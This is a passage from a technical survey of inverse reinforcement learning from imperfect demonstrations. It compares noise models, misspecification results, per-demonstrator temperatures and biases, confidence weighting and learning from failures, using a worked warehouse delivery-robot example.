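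Finally, they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. In their example, teachers choose among three actions and, because of their deviations, a third of them choose each one. Two different sets of shared weights both lead to this even split, but the best action differs between them. So a learner couldn't determine which action is best even with infinitely many teachers.

The idle run violates the assumption that every demonstration is optimal for weights close to the shared ones. The robot could have finished in 1 minute on the same energy, so a 21-minute run is optimal only for someone who doesn't care about time or enjoys delay. The error is also one-sided. A hurried operator's deviation can cancel a thrifty operator's, but no single run can offset a 20-minute delay on a task that takes 1 minute.

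One could still describe the phone call as a rare and very large deviation in one teacher's weights. The second step would then allow a much larger loss, since its bound depends on the average squared deviation. The third step wouldn't apply, because it assumes that deviations in every feature's weight come from the same distribution, and a phone call affects only the weight on time. So the proof that nobody can beat the average doesn't rule out beating it by removing outliers. Noothigattu and colleagues distinguish their problem from one in which only a small fraction of the observations are anomalous.

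Averaging isn't always the best approach, even among like-minded teachers. In a simulation with 500 teachers, three actions and normally distributed deviations, the authors fitted the shared weights to the share of teachers choosing each action. This recovered the best action in nearly every run, including many where it was not the most popular. The method assumes the learner knows the shape of the deviations, and they developed it only for problems with a single decision.

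### Which modelling errors are harmless

Cleaning the data can't make the Boltzmann model an accurate description of how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in such a model a learner can tolerate. Suppose the learner assumes that people turn a reward into behaviour by a rule f, but they use a different rule, g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under f. Then f is *robust* to g if every reward found this way leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter version requires every such reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

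By this definition, the assumption that people behave optimally is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model is much more robust, at least in the action-by-action form that Skalse and Abate study. It leads to the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state and takes every other action at least sometimes. How the mistakes are distributed among the other actions doesn't matter. Under the stricter version of the definition, the model tolerates only a wrong inverse temperature.

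This result doesn't fully apply to MaxEnt IRL. Skalse and Abate also examine the causal entropy model, the later version of the method, and place its robustness between that of the other two models. The action that a demonstrator following this model takes most often may be suboptimal. In the commuter example, the motorway is the best route and has a probability of 40%. If the other three routes all begin with the same turn, the commuter takes that turn 60% of the time, although it leads away from the best route.

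A wrong inverse temperature is also harmless for the causal entropy model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a similar model, in which a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes appears to have a rescaled reward. The robot's run in circles was an error of this type.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, a number γ below one that makes later rewards count for less. The reason is that some changes to a reward leave no trace in behaviour. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Now suppose the demonstrator discounts with γ₁ and the learner with γ₂. The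 addition splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless for someone who discounts with γ₂. The last part is a real bonus for reaching s′, and the demonstrations contain no information about it. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the bonus can outweigh everything else, however close the two discount factors are.

A similar problem arises if the learner has the wrong dynamics, meaning the probabilities that an action leads to each possible next state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend both results using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. They show that with any mismatch in discounting or dynamics, however small, it is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5.

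These negative results matter most for learners that can represent almost any reward. A reward that is a weighted sum of time and distance, for example, usually cannot include an arbitrary bonus in each state. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their results may not hold when the set of possible rewards is restricted.

Their definition covers some poor demonstrations. If the commuter misses her exit one morning in ten, she still takes it on the other nine, so the best action at that junction remains the most common one. But the definition doesn't cover the idle run. Suppose that at one point in the warehouse the operator chooses each minute between driving on and waiting. The nine good runs contribute nine choices to drive on, while the idle run contributes 20 choices to wait and one to drive on. Two thirds of the recorded choices there are therefore to wait, although only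 one run in ten involved any waiting.

A very flexible learner could therefore conclude that the operator likes waiting there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes more generally that any policy that gives every action nonzero probability can be explained by MaxEnt with some reward, which need not be the agent's own.

With only two weights, the learner can't reproduce this mixture of runs. Skalse and Abate's definition leaves out such cases because it covers only behaviour that the assumed model could have produced.

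In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate come closer to addressing the problem of finite samples. They consider small changes to the demonstrator's policy, including the error that comes from estimating it with a limited number of observations. They prove that neither the Boltzmann model nor the causal entropy model guarantees an accurate reward even when these changes are arbitrarily small. But the proof uses rewards close to zero, which describe someone who hardly cares what happens, and they suggest it would be natural to exclude such rewards. They leave a full analysis of finite data to future work.

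### How much damage a small modelling error can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the learned weights. They first show that it need not. For any dataset with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose weights are very different from the ones the learner infers.

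In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator prefers high or low numbers depending on her goal. The learner sees her choose 1 and infers that she prefers high numbers. She actually prefers low numbers but has a strong, unexplained attraction to a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow, her overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. Hong and her co-authors consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the demonstrator's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

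Their second answer is more encouraging. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For whole trajectories, this is

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(ξ) − log q(ξ)]

where p is the demonstrators' actual distribution and q is the model's distribution under the true weights w*. They also assume that the log-likelihood curves downwards at least at some minimum rate c, so that it has a clear peak. In MaxEnt IRL, c is the smallest variance that any direction in feature space has under the model.

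With unlimited data, the bound takes only a few lines. The learner picks the weights ŵ with the highest average log-likelihood. Because the function curves downwards at a rate of at least c, its value at w* is lower than its peak by at least (c/2)‖ŵ − w*‖². Writing q̂ for the model's distribution under ŵ, this gives

(c/2)‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ E_p[log q̂(ξ)] − E_p[log q(ξ)] = KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖q̂) ≤ KL(p‖q)

The squared error in the weights is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence. Hong and colleagues prove a version of this bound for individual actions, averaged over datasets. They define the true weights as those a correct model would infer from the same data, so their bound excludes ordinary sampling error.

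This leads them to bounds for a wrong discount factor and wrong dynamics, the two errors for which Skalse and Abate rule out any guarantee. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The bounds assume that the likelihood has a single clear peak, so two different sets of weights can't explain the behaviour equally well. This excludes the kind of hidden bonus described above, which Skalse and Abate allow for.

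Hong and her co-authors tested their bound on small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, misjudged the dynamics or were still learning the game. In each case, a small error in the model went with a small error in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity. The reward error fell as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the human behaviour.

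These experiments concern habits that appear throughout the data. Even the human test pooled the ten players' trajectories into one policy that imitated them, so it didn't examine how a single terrible player affects the estimate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both this work and Skalse and Abate's as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle, though Hong and her co-authors' conclusion was mostly optimistic. The 2025 paper proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards, so that a learner can learn from data how behaviour relates to rewards.

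The bound applies to a few bad trajectories, but it may be too loose to help. Suppose that competent runs of the delivery robot follow the Boltzmann model with a weight of 1 per minute, and that a phone call adds 20 minutes to one run in ten. The model correctly describes 90% of the runs, but the delayed runs are nearly 50 million times more common than it predicts. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, and comes to 1.67. The weight on time actually falls by 0.67. Since c is 1 for weights between 0 and 1, the bound allows the weight to change by up to 1.83, which is more than enough to bring it to zero.

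| Share of delayed runs | KL divergence | Largest change the bound allows | Actual change | Value of a minute (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.67 | 1.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

If only one run in a hundred is delayed, the bound becomes informative, and the learned value of a minute stays above the 1.5 watt-hours at which the planner chooses route B. A filter that caught nine out of ten delayed runs would therefore correct this decision. This fits the result of the cursor-pointing test, where the first deletions helped most.

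## Modelling how poor demonstrators behave

Instead of deleting poor runs with a filter, a learner can keep every run and change what it assumes about the person who produced it. MaxEnt IRL uses one noise model for everyone, so it treats the operator as equally careful on the 21-minute delivery and the other nine runs. If the learner could treat the operator as distracted on that delivery, the delay would be less surprising and would shift the weights less.

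Simulations suggest that the choice of noise model matters greatly. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann noise when the person is actually, for example, short-sighted greatly harms reward inference. Knowing the type of irrationality, even without its exact degree, was often enough to get much better results. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting the inverse temperature too high is particularly harmful. Estimating it from behaviour avoids this error and helps with many systematic biases. In the warehouse, the plain method sets the inverse temperature too high for exactly one run.

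### A separate temperature for the idle run

Suppose the learner keeps the inverse temperature of the nine good runs at 1 and fits a separate value, β, for the idle run. The density of that run becomes

p(t, e) = β²w₁w₂ exp(−β(w₁t + w₂e))

The log-likelihood of all ten runs now has three unknowns. It is highest where its slopes are zero:

10/w₁ = 9 × 1 + 21β

10/w₂ = 9 × 2 + 2β

2/β = 21w₁ + 2w₂

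The solution is β ≈ 0.10, with weights of about 0.90 per minute and 0.55 per watt-hour. A minute is then worth 1.64 watt-hours, compared with 2 without the idle run and 0.67 when all ten runs share one temperature. Since 1.64 is above 1.5, the planner chooses route B again.

The idle run's pull on the time weight shrinks for two reasons. Its contribution to the slope is

(β/10) × (E_β[t] − 21)

where E_β[t] = 1/(βw₁) is the average time of an operator with that temperature. The factor β cuts the contribution to a tenth. The average time also rises to 11.1 minutes, so 21 minutes is less of a surprise. Together, these reduce the pull from 1.8 to about 0.1.

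The idle run still biases the weights because a temperature can only describe an operator as worse at everything. The third equation makes the run's total cost typical for a distracted operator, but it can't make the time and the energy typical separately. At β = 0.10, the expected time is 11.1 minutes and the expected energy is 18.2 watt-hours. The actual run took 21 minutes and used only 2 watt-hours, so it lowers the weight on time and raises the weight on energy. If the operator had driven in circles for 21 minutes and used 42 watt-hours, the fit would give β = 1/21 and return the weights to exactly 1 and 0.5.

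A separate temperature also limits the harm that one run can do, however long it lasts.

| Length of the tenth run (minutes) | Its fitted β | Value of a minute, own β (Wh) | Value of a minute, shared β (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.74 | 1.43 |
| 21 | 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| 201 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.10 |

As the tenth run gets longer, its fitted β falls almost in proportion, and the value of a minute never drops below 1.6. But with eight good runs and two idle ones, the value falls to 1.29 and the planner chooses route A again.

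The learner doesn't need the bad run to be labelled in advance. If it estimates a separate β for each run, the nine identical runs get the same value, the idle run gets a tenth of that value, and the trade-off is again 1.64. But real runs differ, and a β estimated from a single run is very unreliable. Practical methods therefore need a further assumption, either about how often people perform very badly or about which runs came from the same person. The counterexample in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* showed that even a correct β for each demonstrator may not be enough.

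### Assuming that gross errors are rare

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, assume that most behaviour is nearly optimal and that a small part, which they call sparse noise, is grossly wrong. In one of their examples, most of a city's taxi drivers take efficient routes, but a few are new to the job or make detours to raise the fare.

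Their starting point is an action-by-action Boltzmann model:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and α is an inverse temperature between 0 and 1. Earlier Bayesian methods used one known α for all the data. Zheng et al. give each action its own α, which the learner has to infer. An action's influence on the reward estimate falls from almost full when its α is near 1 to almost none when its α is near 0.

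The sparsity comes from the prior, the distribution the learner assumes for α before seeing the data. Here α = exp(−γ²), and γ has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. A normal distribution would be easier to compute with, but it fits the assumption of sparsity less well. At α = 0.9, a small lapse, the density of a Laplace distribution with rate 1.5 is 61% of its peak, while that of a normal distribution with the same height at γ = 0 is 83%. At α = 0.1, a gross error, the Laplace density is 10% of its peak and the normal density is below 2%. The Laplace prior therefore makes many small lapses a less probable explanation of the data, and a few large errors a more probable one, than the normal prior would.

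The fitting procedure is a version of expectation–maximisation. The learner uses the current reward to estimate how reliable each action is, then re-estimates the reward, giving less weight to the unreliable actions. It repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Zheng and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents crossing a grid, using one α per trajectory instead of one per action. They made 10% of the trajectories bad, with an average α of 0.1, while the rest averaged 0.9. The Laplace version recovered the rewards more accurately than a version with a normal prior, and both did better than the standard method with a fixed α. The Laplace version was also the best at telling the bad trajectories from the good ones.

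They then used more than 3,000 taxi trips from a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. About 10% of the training trips were anomalous, either because the taxi was empty or because human labellers had marked an obvious detour. The test set contained only trips with passengers. For the robust method, the negative log-likelihood of these trips clustered around 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of about 96% for each action the driver took. The two methods it was compared with did worse.

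The researchers set the noise level at 10% themselves, so their test shows that the method can cope with that much noise but provides little evidence for the paper's conclusion that sparse noise is common in real traffic data. Unlike the researchers in the 2008 taxi study, they deliberately left poor trips in the training data.

Whether errors are rare can depend on whether the learner counts runs or actions. In the warehouse, only one run in ten is idle, so an α for each run fits the assumption that errors are rare. But at the spot where the robot stood still, most of the recorded choices were to wait. With an α for each action, the learner could treat waiting there as normal and driving as the error.

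### Correcting for similar trajectories

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) identifies a different fault in the Boltzmann model. The model's predictions depend on how many similar options exist. If two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two near-copies of the right path lowers the probability of going left to 25%, although the left path has not changed.

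Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−w · f(ξ)) / d(ξ), where d(ξ) = ∫ s(f(ξ), f(ξ′)) dξ′

The function s measures how similar two trajectories' features are. Bobu and her co-authors use a bell curve that falls off with distance and choose its width automatically from a sample of trajectories. The three nearly identical paths on the right then have roughly the same combined probability as a single path.

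An online experiment tested the predictions of the Boltzmann model and LESS. In a control group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left path. Another group of 37 people saw one good path on the left and three on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, a statistically significant difference from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

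The correction can change the learned trade-off even when every demonstration is sound. If LESS counts the commuter's high street and riverside road as one option and leaves the other routes separate, matching her averages gives that option a probability of 40%, the same as the motorway. The weights become 0.139 per minute and 0.139 per kilometre, so the model estimates that she would accept one extra minute of travel to avoid a kilometre. The Boltzmann model's estimate was half a minute, only because it counted the riverside road as a separate option.

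LESS helps much less with outliers. The density d(ξ) doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out when the log-likelihood is differentiated. The gradient has the same form as before, except that the model's average is now computed under LESS, so a demonstration's influence on the gradient still grows with its distance from that average. In the warehouse, every combination of time and energy is equally available, so the density is uniform apart from a small effect near zero. The idle run would reduce the value of a minute to about 0.67 watt-hours, as it did without the correction.

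The correction matters more when the trajectories are unevenly spread. Bobu and colleagues show that the Boltzmann learner infers too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, where many alternatives look just as good, and too much from one in a sparse region. In one simulation, the sparse demonstrations outweighed two others that suggested a different goal. The learner happened to infer the right goal, but they note that it would have been confidently wrong if the misleading pair had been in the sparse region. A clumsy run that resembles few other possible runs would have the same undue influence, which LESS would reduce.

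LESS had mixed results in tests on a robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, and the researchers repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative trajectories. When the robot was learning from one person's demonstration to keep away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model, as long as the samples had no more than 100 trajectories. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and her co-authors suggest that sparse demonstrations dominated the Boltzmann estimate each time, which made it stable but not necessarily accurate. They could not check its accuracy because they had no true reward to compare it with.

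### A bias and a temperature for each person

A temperature describes how often people slip, but some demonstrators pursue a slightly wrong goal with great consistency. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model both. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i an inverse temperature βᵢ and a bias bᵢ, which is added to the shared weights. Written with costs, and for actions with certain outcomes, the model is

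Pᵢ(ξ) ∝ exp(−βᵢ(w + bᵢ) · f(ξ))

The learner has to know who produced each demonstration, but not how good anyone is. It fits w and all the biases and temperatures together by maximum likelihood. The slope for the shared weights is

∇_w L = Σ βᵢ (Eᵢ[f] − f̄ᵢ)

where f̄ᵢ is the average of demonstrator i's own features and Eᵢ[f] is what the model expects from that person. Erratic demonstrators have a low βᵢ and therefore count for less. Each temperature adjusts until the person's average cost, under the weights the model ascribes to them, equals the cost the model predicts. With every bias at zero and every temperature at 1, the method becomes ordinary MaxEnt IRL.

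In their first experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators on a grid, with 40 trajectories from each. They tried 121 combinations of randomness and bias, running each 100 times. On average, IRLEED's behaviour scored 30.3% higher than MaxEnt IRL's. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were consistent but biased, a case where a temperature alone helps little.

They also tested a neural-network version of IRLEED on more complex tasks. They compared it mainly with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the method they had built it on, and also with ILEED, an earlier method that models expertise without a bias term. On a simulated lunar landing with erratic and biased demonstrators, and no further training in the simulator, IRLEED reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score, compared with 0.81 times for IQ and 0.84 times for ILEED. With clean demonstrations, all three methods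 scored within 2% of the best demonstrator.

The simulated demonstrators followed the same kind of model that IRLEED assumes, with a random bias and a degree of randomness, so these tests favour IRLEED. A harder test mixed recordings of a trained program and human players on two Atari games.

| Training data | Game | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | Space Invaders | 783 | 754 | 768 |
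| Program and humans | Space Invaders | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Program only | Qbert | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Program and humans | Qbert | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

IRLEED was the only method that gained much from the human recordings. The humans played Space Invaders better than the program, averaging 1,801 points to its 1,285, but their recordings caused trouble because they had different colours and a different frame rate. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can combine mismatched sources, but not that it can cope with incompetent demonstrators.

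The test closest to the outlier problem used a simulated hopping robot. Beliaev and Pedarsani took demonstrations from three policies that scored 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED learned better behaviour than IQ from the mixture, but training on the best source alone worked better still. That requires knowing which source is best.

### Explaining away real preferences

Every addition to the noise model gives the learner another way to explain a run without changing the weights, even when the weights should change. Suppose the tenth delivery had no phone call, and the operator deliberately drove slowly to save energy, taking 4 minutes and using 1 watt-hour, half the usual amount. With one temperature for all runs, a minute is worth 1.46 watt-hours and the planner chooses route A. With a separate temperature for the tenth run, that run gets β = 0.47, a minute is worth about 1.7 watt-hours and the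 planner chooses route B. The separate temperature makes the learner treat the attempt to save energy as carelessness, so the operator's preference has much less influence on the route.

Bias terms make the problem worse. Adding any amount to the shared weights and subtracting it from everyone's bias leaves the likelihood unchanged. If each of the ten warehouse runs came from a different operator, shared weights of (1, 0.5), (0, 0) or (100, 3) would fit equally well, because the biases could make up the difference. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that nothing in the likelihood stops the method from learning a shared reward of zero and explaining everyone's behaviour by their bias. The same ambiguity underlies a general impossibility result on separating people's goals from their errors.

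Their remedy is to penalise the squared size of the biases, on the assumption that everyone's goal is close to the shared one. In a simplified version for the warehouse, all the temperatures stay at 1 and the penalty is very light. Each operator's own weights then match that operator's run, giving (1, 0.5) for the nine good ones and (0.048, 0.5) for the idle one. The penalty is smallest when the shared weights are the average of these, (0.905, 0.5), so a minute is worth 1.81 watt-hours. This is closer to 2 than with the temperature alone, because the learner now averages weights instead of times, and a single operator can reduce the average time weight by at most a tenth.

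However, the penalty settles the ambiguity by assumption, so it would treat a minority with a legitimate preference the same way as the idle operator. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary MaxEnt IRL. They argue that a guarantee would need further assumptions and is not crucial, and they rely on experiments instead. Outside the grid world, they measured performance but didn't check the recovered reward.

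Assuming that noise is sparse also answers the objection in part, because a preference that many people share can't be a rare error. The assumption doesn't safeguard preferences that only a few people hold. Zheng and colleagues, for example, counted empty taxis in Shenzhen as anomalies, but a driver looking for passengers may be driving very competently towards a different goal. Discounting those trips is right if the aim is to learn how to carry passengers, but not if it is to learn what taxi drivers want.

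Another approach is to ask the person for new demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own inverse temperature, which represents how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. In their model, a feature's inverse temperature and its weight appear only as a product. If the product is near zero, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the feature or merely neglected it. The robot therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations, tells the person which they are, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then fits the model to both sets together, giving the neglected features a low inverse temperature in the old set and a high one in the new set.

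They tried this with 12 people who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot only showed what it had learned so far. Most of the benefit came from the separate temperatures. When the researchers applied these in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Merker and colleagues reply that a learner may assume people attended to a feature only if it has asked them to. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the effect of detection errors.

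In the warehouse, their approach would probably lead to a useful request for new runs in which the operator attends to time. Energy doesn't vary across the ten runs, while time has a variance of 40, all of it due to the idle run. In the new runs, the operator would presumably not stop for a phone call. But the method assumes that attention to a feature stays constant throughout the first set of demonstrations, so it would give time a low temperature in all ten runs and discard most of what the nine good ones had shown about it.

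*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture of one good and one poor policy, in unknown proportions that differ from person to person. The learner starts with random values for these proportions. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, converts the output into a score for how likely the action is to be good, and uses the scores to update the proportions. The fit can swap the good and poor policies, so an expert checks five actions to identify which is which, though checking just one worked about as well.

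This learner uses the scores as a reward and doesn't estimate trade-offs between known costs, so its results bear only indirectly on MaxEnt IRL. With six demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, its simulated four-legged robot scored 6,085, against 1,428 for ILEED. It also beat the 5,660 scored by a standard imitation method trained only on the good actions. When every demonstrator had between 5% and 15% good actions, the first round of labelling was much less reliable. In one task, only 43% of the actions it labelled good were good, though later practice in the simulator raised this to 92%.

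The data fitted the assumptions unusually well because Pan and colleagues had built every demonstrator from the same two policies. For the later training, they also set the share of actions kept as good to match the true average, which nobody would know for real demonstrators.

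## Weighting and ranking demonstrations by quality

To model temperatures and biases, the learner must assume something about how people go wrong. A warehouse supervisor may not know why the tenth delivery took 21 minutes, but she can see that it was worse than the others. Another group of methods therefore relies only on information about which demonstrations are better, which people can supply as scores, labels of success or failure, or a ranking.

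Judging a performance is often easier than giving one. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee et al., 2019) gives the example of basketball. Professional teams lose the ball 14.3 times per game, so recordings of their games contain many mistakes, which an ordinary fan can point out without being able to play at that level.

### A weight for each demonstration

The simplest way to use a score is to turn it into a confidence weight, a number cᵢ that says how much demonstration i should count. The learner then maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

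L_c(w) = Σ cᵢ log P(ξᵢ) / Σ cᵢ

The slope has the same form as before, except that the learner now matches the weighted average of the demonstrations' features. Suppose the delivery robot's nine good runs have a confidence weight of 1 and the idle run has a confidence weight of c. The average time is then (9 + 21c)/(9 + c) and the average energy is (18 + 2c)/(9 + c). Each cost weight is 1 divided by its average, so the value of a minute in watt-hours is

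w₁/w₂ = (18 + 2c) / (9 + 21c)

With c = 0.1 this comes to 1.64, exactly the same as when the idle run had its own inverse temperature of 0.1. Both methods multiply the idle run's minutes and watt-hours by 0.1 before adding them to the totals for the other nine runs. They differ only in the number of runs they then divide by, which is 9.1 with the confidence weight and 10 with the temperature. Since each method uses the same divisor for time and energy, this difference affects only the scale of the cost weights, which are 0.82 and 0.50 with the confidence weight and 0.90 and 0.55 with the temperature. The match is exact because halving the inverse temperature in this example doubles both averages. It would not be exact in the commuter's problem, which has only four routes.

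The two methods give different results when the outlier gets worse. If the tenth run takes 201 minutes, its fitted inverse temperature falls to 0.01 and a minute is still worth 1.60 watt-hours. With a fixed confidence weight of 0.1, the value of a minute drops to 0.63 watt-hours. For the planner to choose route B, the confidence weight must be below about 0.15 for a 21-minute run and below about 0.015 for a 201-minute run. Giving every terrible run a weight of 0.1 therefore reduces the damage but does not bound it.

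Wu and his co-authors avoid this problem by defining confidence as a probability instead of a mark. Let p(x) be the frequency of a state and action x in the whole dataset, r(x) the probability that x came from the optimal policy, and α the share of the dataset that did. By Bayes' rule, the frequency of x under the optimal policy is

p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x) / α

Weighting each recorded action by r(x)/α therefore turns a mixed dataset into an optimal one if the scores are correct. No competent operator would leave the robot standing for 20 minutes, so the correct confidence for that wait is 0, and the value of a minute returns to 2.

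Wu and colleagues assume that people score only some of the actions, because scoring all of them would take a lot of work. Their first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored and unscored actions to predict the missing scores, and then learns from the weighted data. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second classifier to tell the learner's actions from the demonstrator's and rewards the learner for actions that this classifier misclassifies as the demonstrator's. The other method, IC-GAIL, does not predict scores. It mixes the learner's behaviour with the poor part of the data in the right proportion and trains the learner until this mixture resembles the full dataset, which can only happen once the learner's behaviour resembles the optimal part.

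They tested both on simulated robots, with equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and two half-trained ones. Only 20% of the data had scores. On a performance scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the optimal policy, IC-GAIL came close to 1 in four tasks. Weighting the scored data alone reached only about 0.2 in a walking task, though at least 0.4 in the others.

The scores in this experiment came from a classifier that the researchers had already trained on the demonstrations, not from people. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm in the one task where the researchers tried it, which they take as a sign that the methods could cope with human scorers. But the scores enter the objective linearly, so random errors cancel over thousands of actions, while consistent errors, such as always overrating slow, careful driving, do not.

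Later researchers often had no such scores. To include 2IWIL in a comparison, *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) used each demonstrator's normalised reward as the confidence score, although the reward is what inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to find. The same comparison includes WGAIL, which needs no scores because it calculates confidence weights during training from the classifier's output and the learner's probability of taking each action.

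### Weights from entropy

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, also do without scores. They assume that a bad demonstration makes the data as a whole look more random. For any given set of confidence weights, their learner finds the policy with the greatest entropy that matches the weighted average features. It then chooses the confidence weights that make this greatest entropy as small as possible:

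min over c, max over π: H_c(π), with 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ cᵢ = M

The user has to set M, the minimum number of demonstrations to trust. Without this minimum, the learner could reduce the entropy to zero by ignoring all the data.

The rule works well for the idle run in the warehouse. The entropy of the fitted model is 2 plus the logarithms of the average time and the average energy. With M = 9, any weight on the idle run raises the average time, so the learner gives it zero weight and recovers the value of 2 watt-hours per minute. With M = 10, it has to keep every run. But the rule would also discard the careful operator's run of 4 minutes and 1 watt-hour, because including it raises the entropy too. The rule removes unusual runs, so a real preference for saving energy can look like an error, as it can with a separate temperature.

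In a five-by-five grid, Hussein and his co-authors gave the learner two correct demonstrations and then added bad ones.

| Demonstrations | Weight on each correct one | Weight on the bad ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 0.5 | – | 100% |
| Two correct, plus adversarial | 0.5 | 0 | 83% |
| Two correct, plus random | 0.5 | 0 | 92% |

Accuracy fell even though the bad demonstrations had no weight, so identifying them was not enough to restore the original result. The method could identify random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones, but it could not do this with adversarial demonstrations, because their errors are consistent and add no more randomness than consistent successes. In two standard control tasks, performance dropped to roughly that of a random policy once most demonstrations were adversarial. The method also copies behaviour directly and learns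 no cost function, so the delivery robot could not use it to choose between two new routes.

### Learning from labelled failures

If someone labels the idle run as a failure, the learner can leave it out of the average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends the causal version of MaxEnt IRL so that the learner can also learn from failures. The learned behaviour must still match the average features of the successes, but the objective also rewards it for differing from the average features of the failures.

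Written with costs, each feature's weight becomes the sum of two parts. The learner adjusts the first part step by step until the behaviour matches the successes. The second part has a direct formula:

w_k(failures) = (f̄_k(failures) − E[f_k]) / λ

Here E[f_k] is the average of feature k under the current behaviour, and λ controls how strongly failures count. If the failures took longer than the learner's current behaviour, the learned reward penalises time more. If they used the same amount of energy, the weight on energy doesn't change. This matters because a failure is often wrong in only one respect, and the label doesn't identify which. A small λ can make the learning oscillate, so Shiarlis and his co-authors start with a large value, which gives the failures almost no influence, and gradually reduce it.

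In the warehouse example, the failed idle run would have no lasting effect, because the successful runs already determine both cost weights. With λ = 100, the idle run contributes (21 − 1)/100 = 0.2 to the weight on time. The learned behaviour must still match the successful runs' average of 1 minute, which requires a total weight on time of 1, so the part learned from the successful runs settles at 0.8.

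Failed demonstrations are more useful when the successful ones don't determine all the reward weights. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. MaxEnt IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, presumably because the successful runs contained little information about that area. With failures included, the learner assigned a low reward to the obstacle and its surroundings. It also did better from new starting positions.

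To test the method on real data, Shiarlis and colleagues recorded 47 runs in which an expert drove a telepresence robot towards a person while politely avoiding someone else. For safety, they staged 59 failures in a simulator by running into people, following them or standing too close. Learning from both sets gave better results than learning from the successes alone. However, the true rewards were unknown, so the researchers ran ordinary causal entropy IRL on each set, treated the resulting rewards as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. The experiment therefore measured how well the method recovers a reward that MaxEnt IRL can already represent. The deliberate failures may also have been easier to learn from than a distracted operator's mistakes.

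### Learning from ranked pairs

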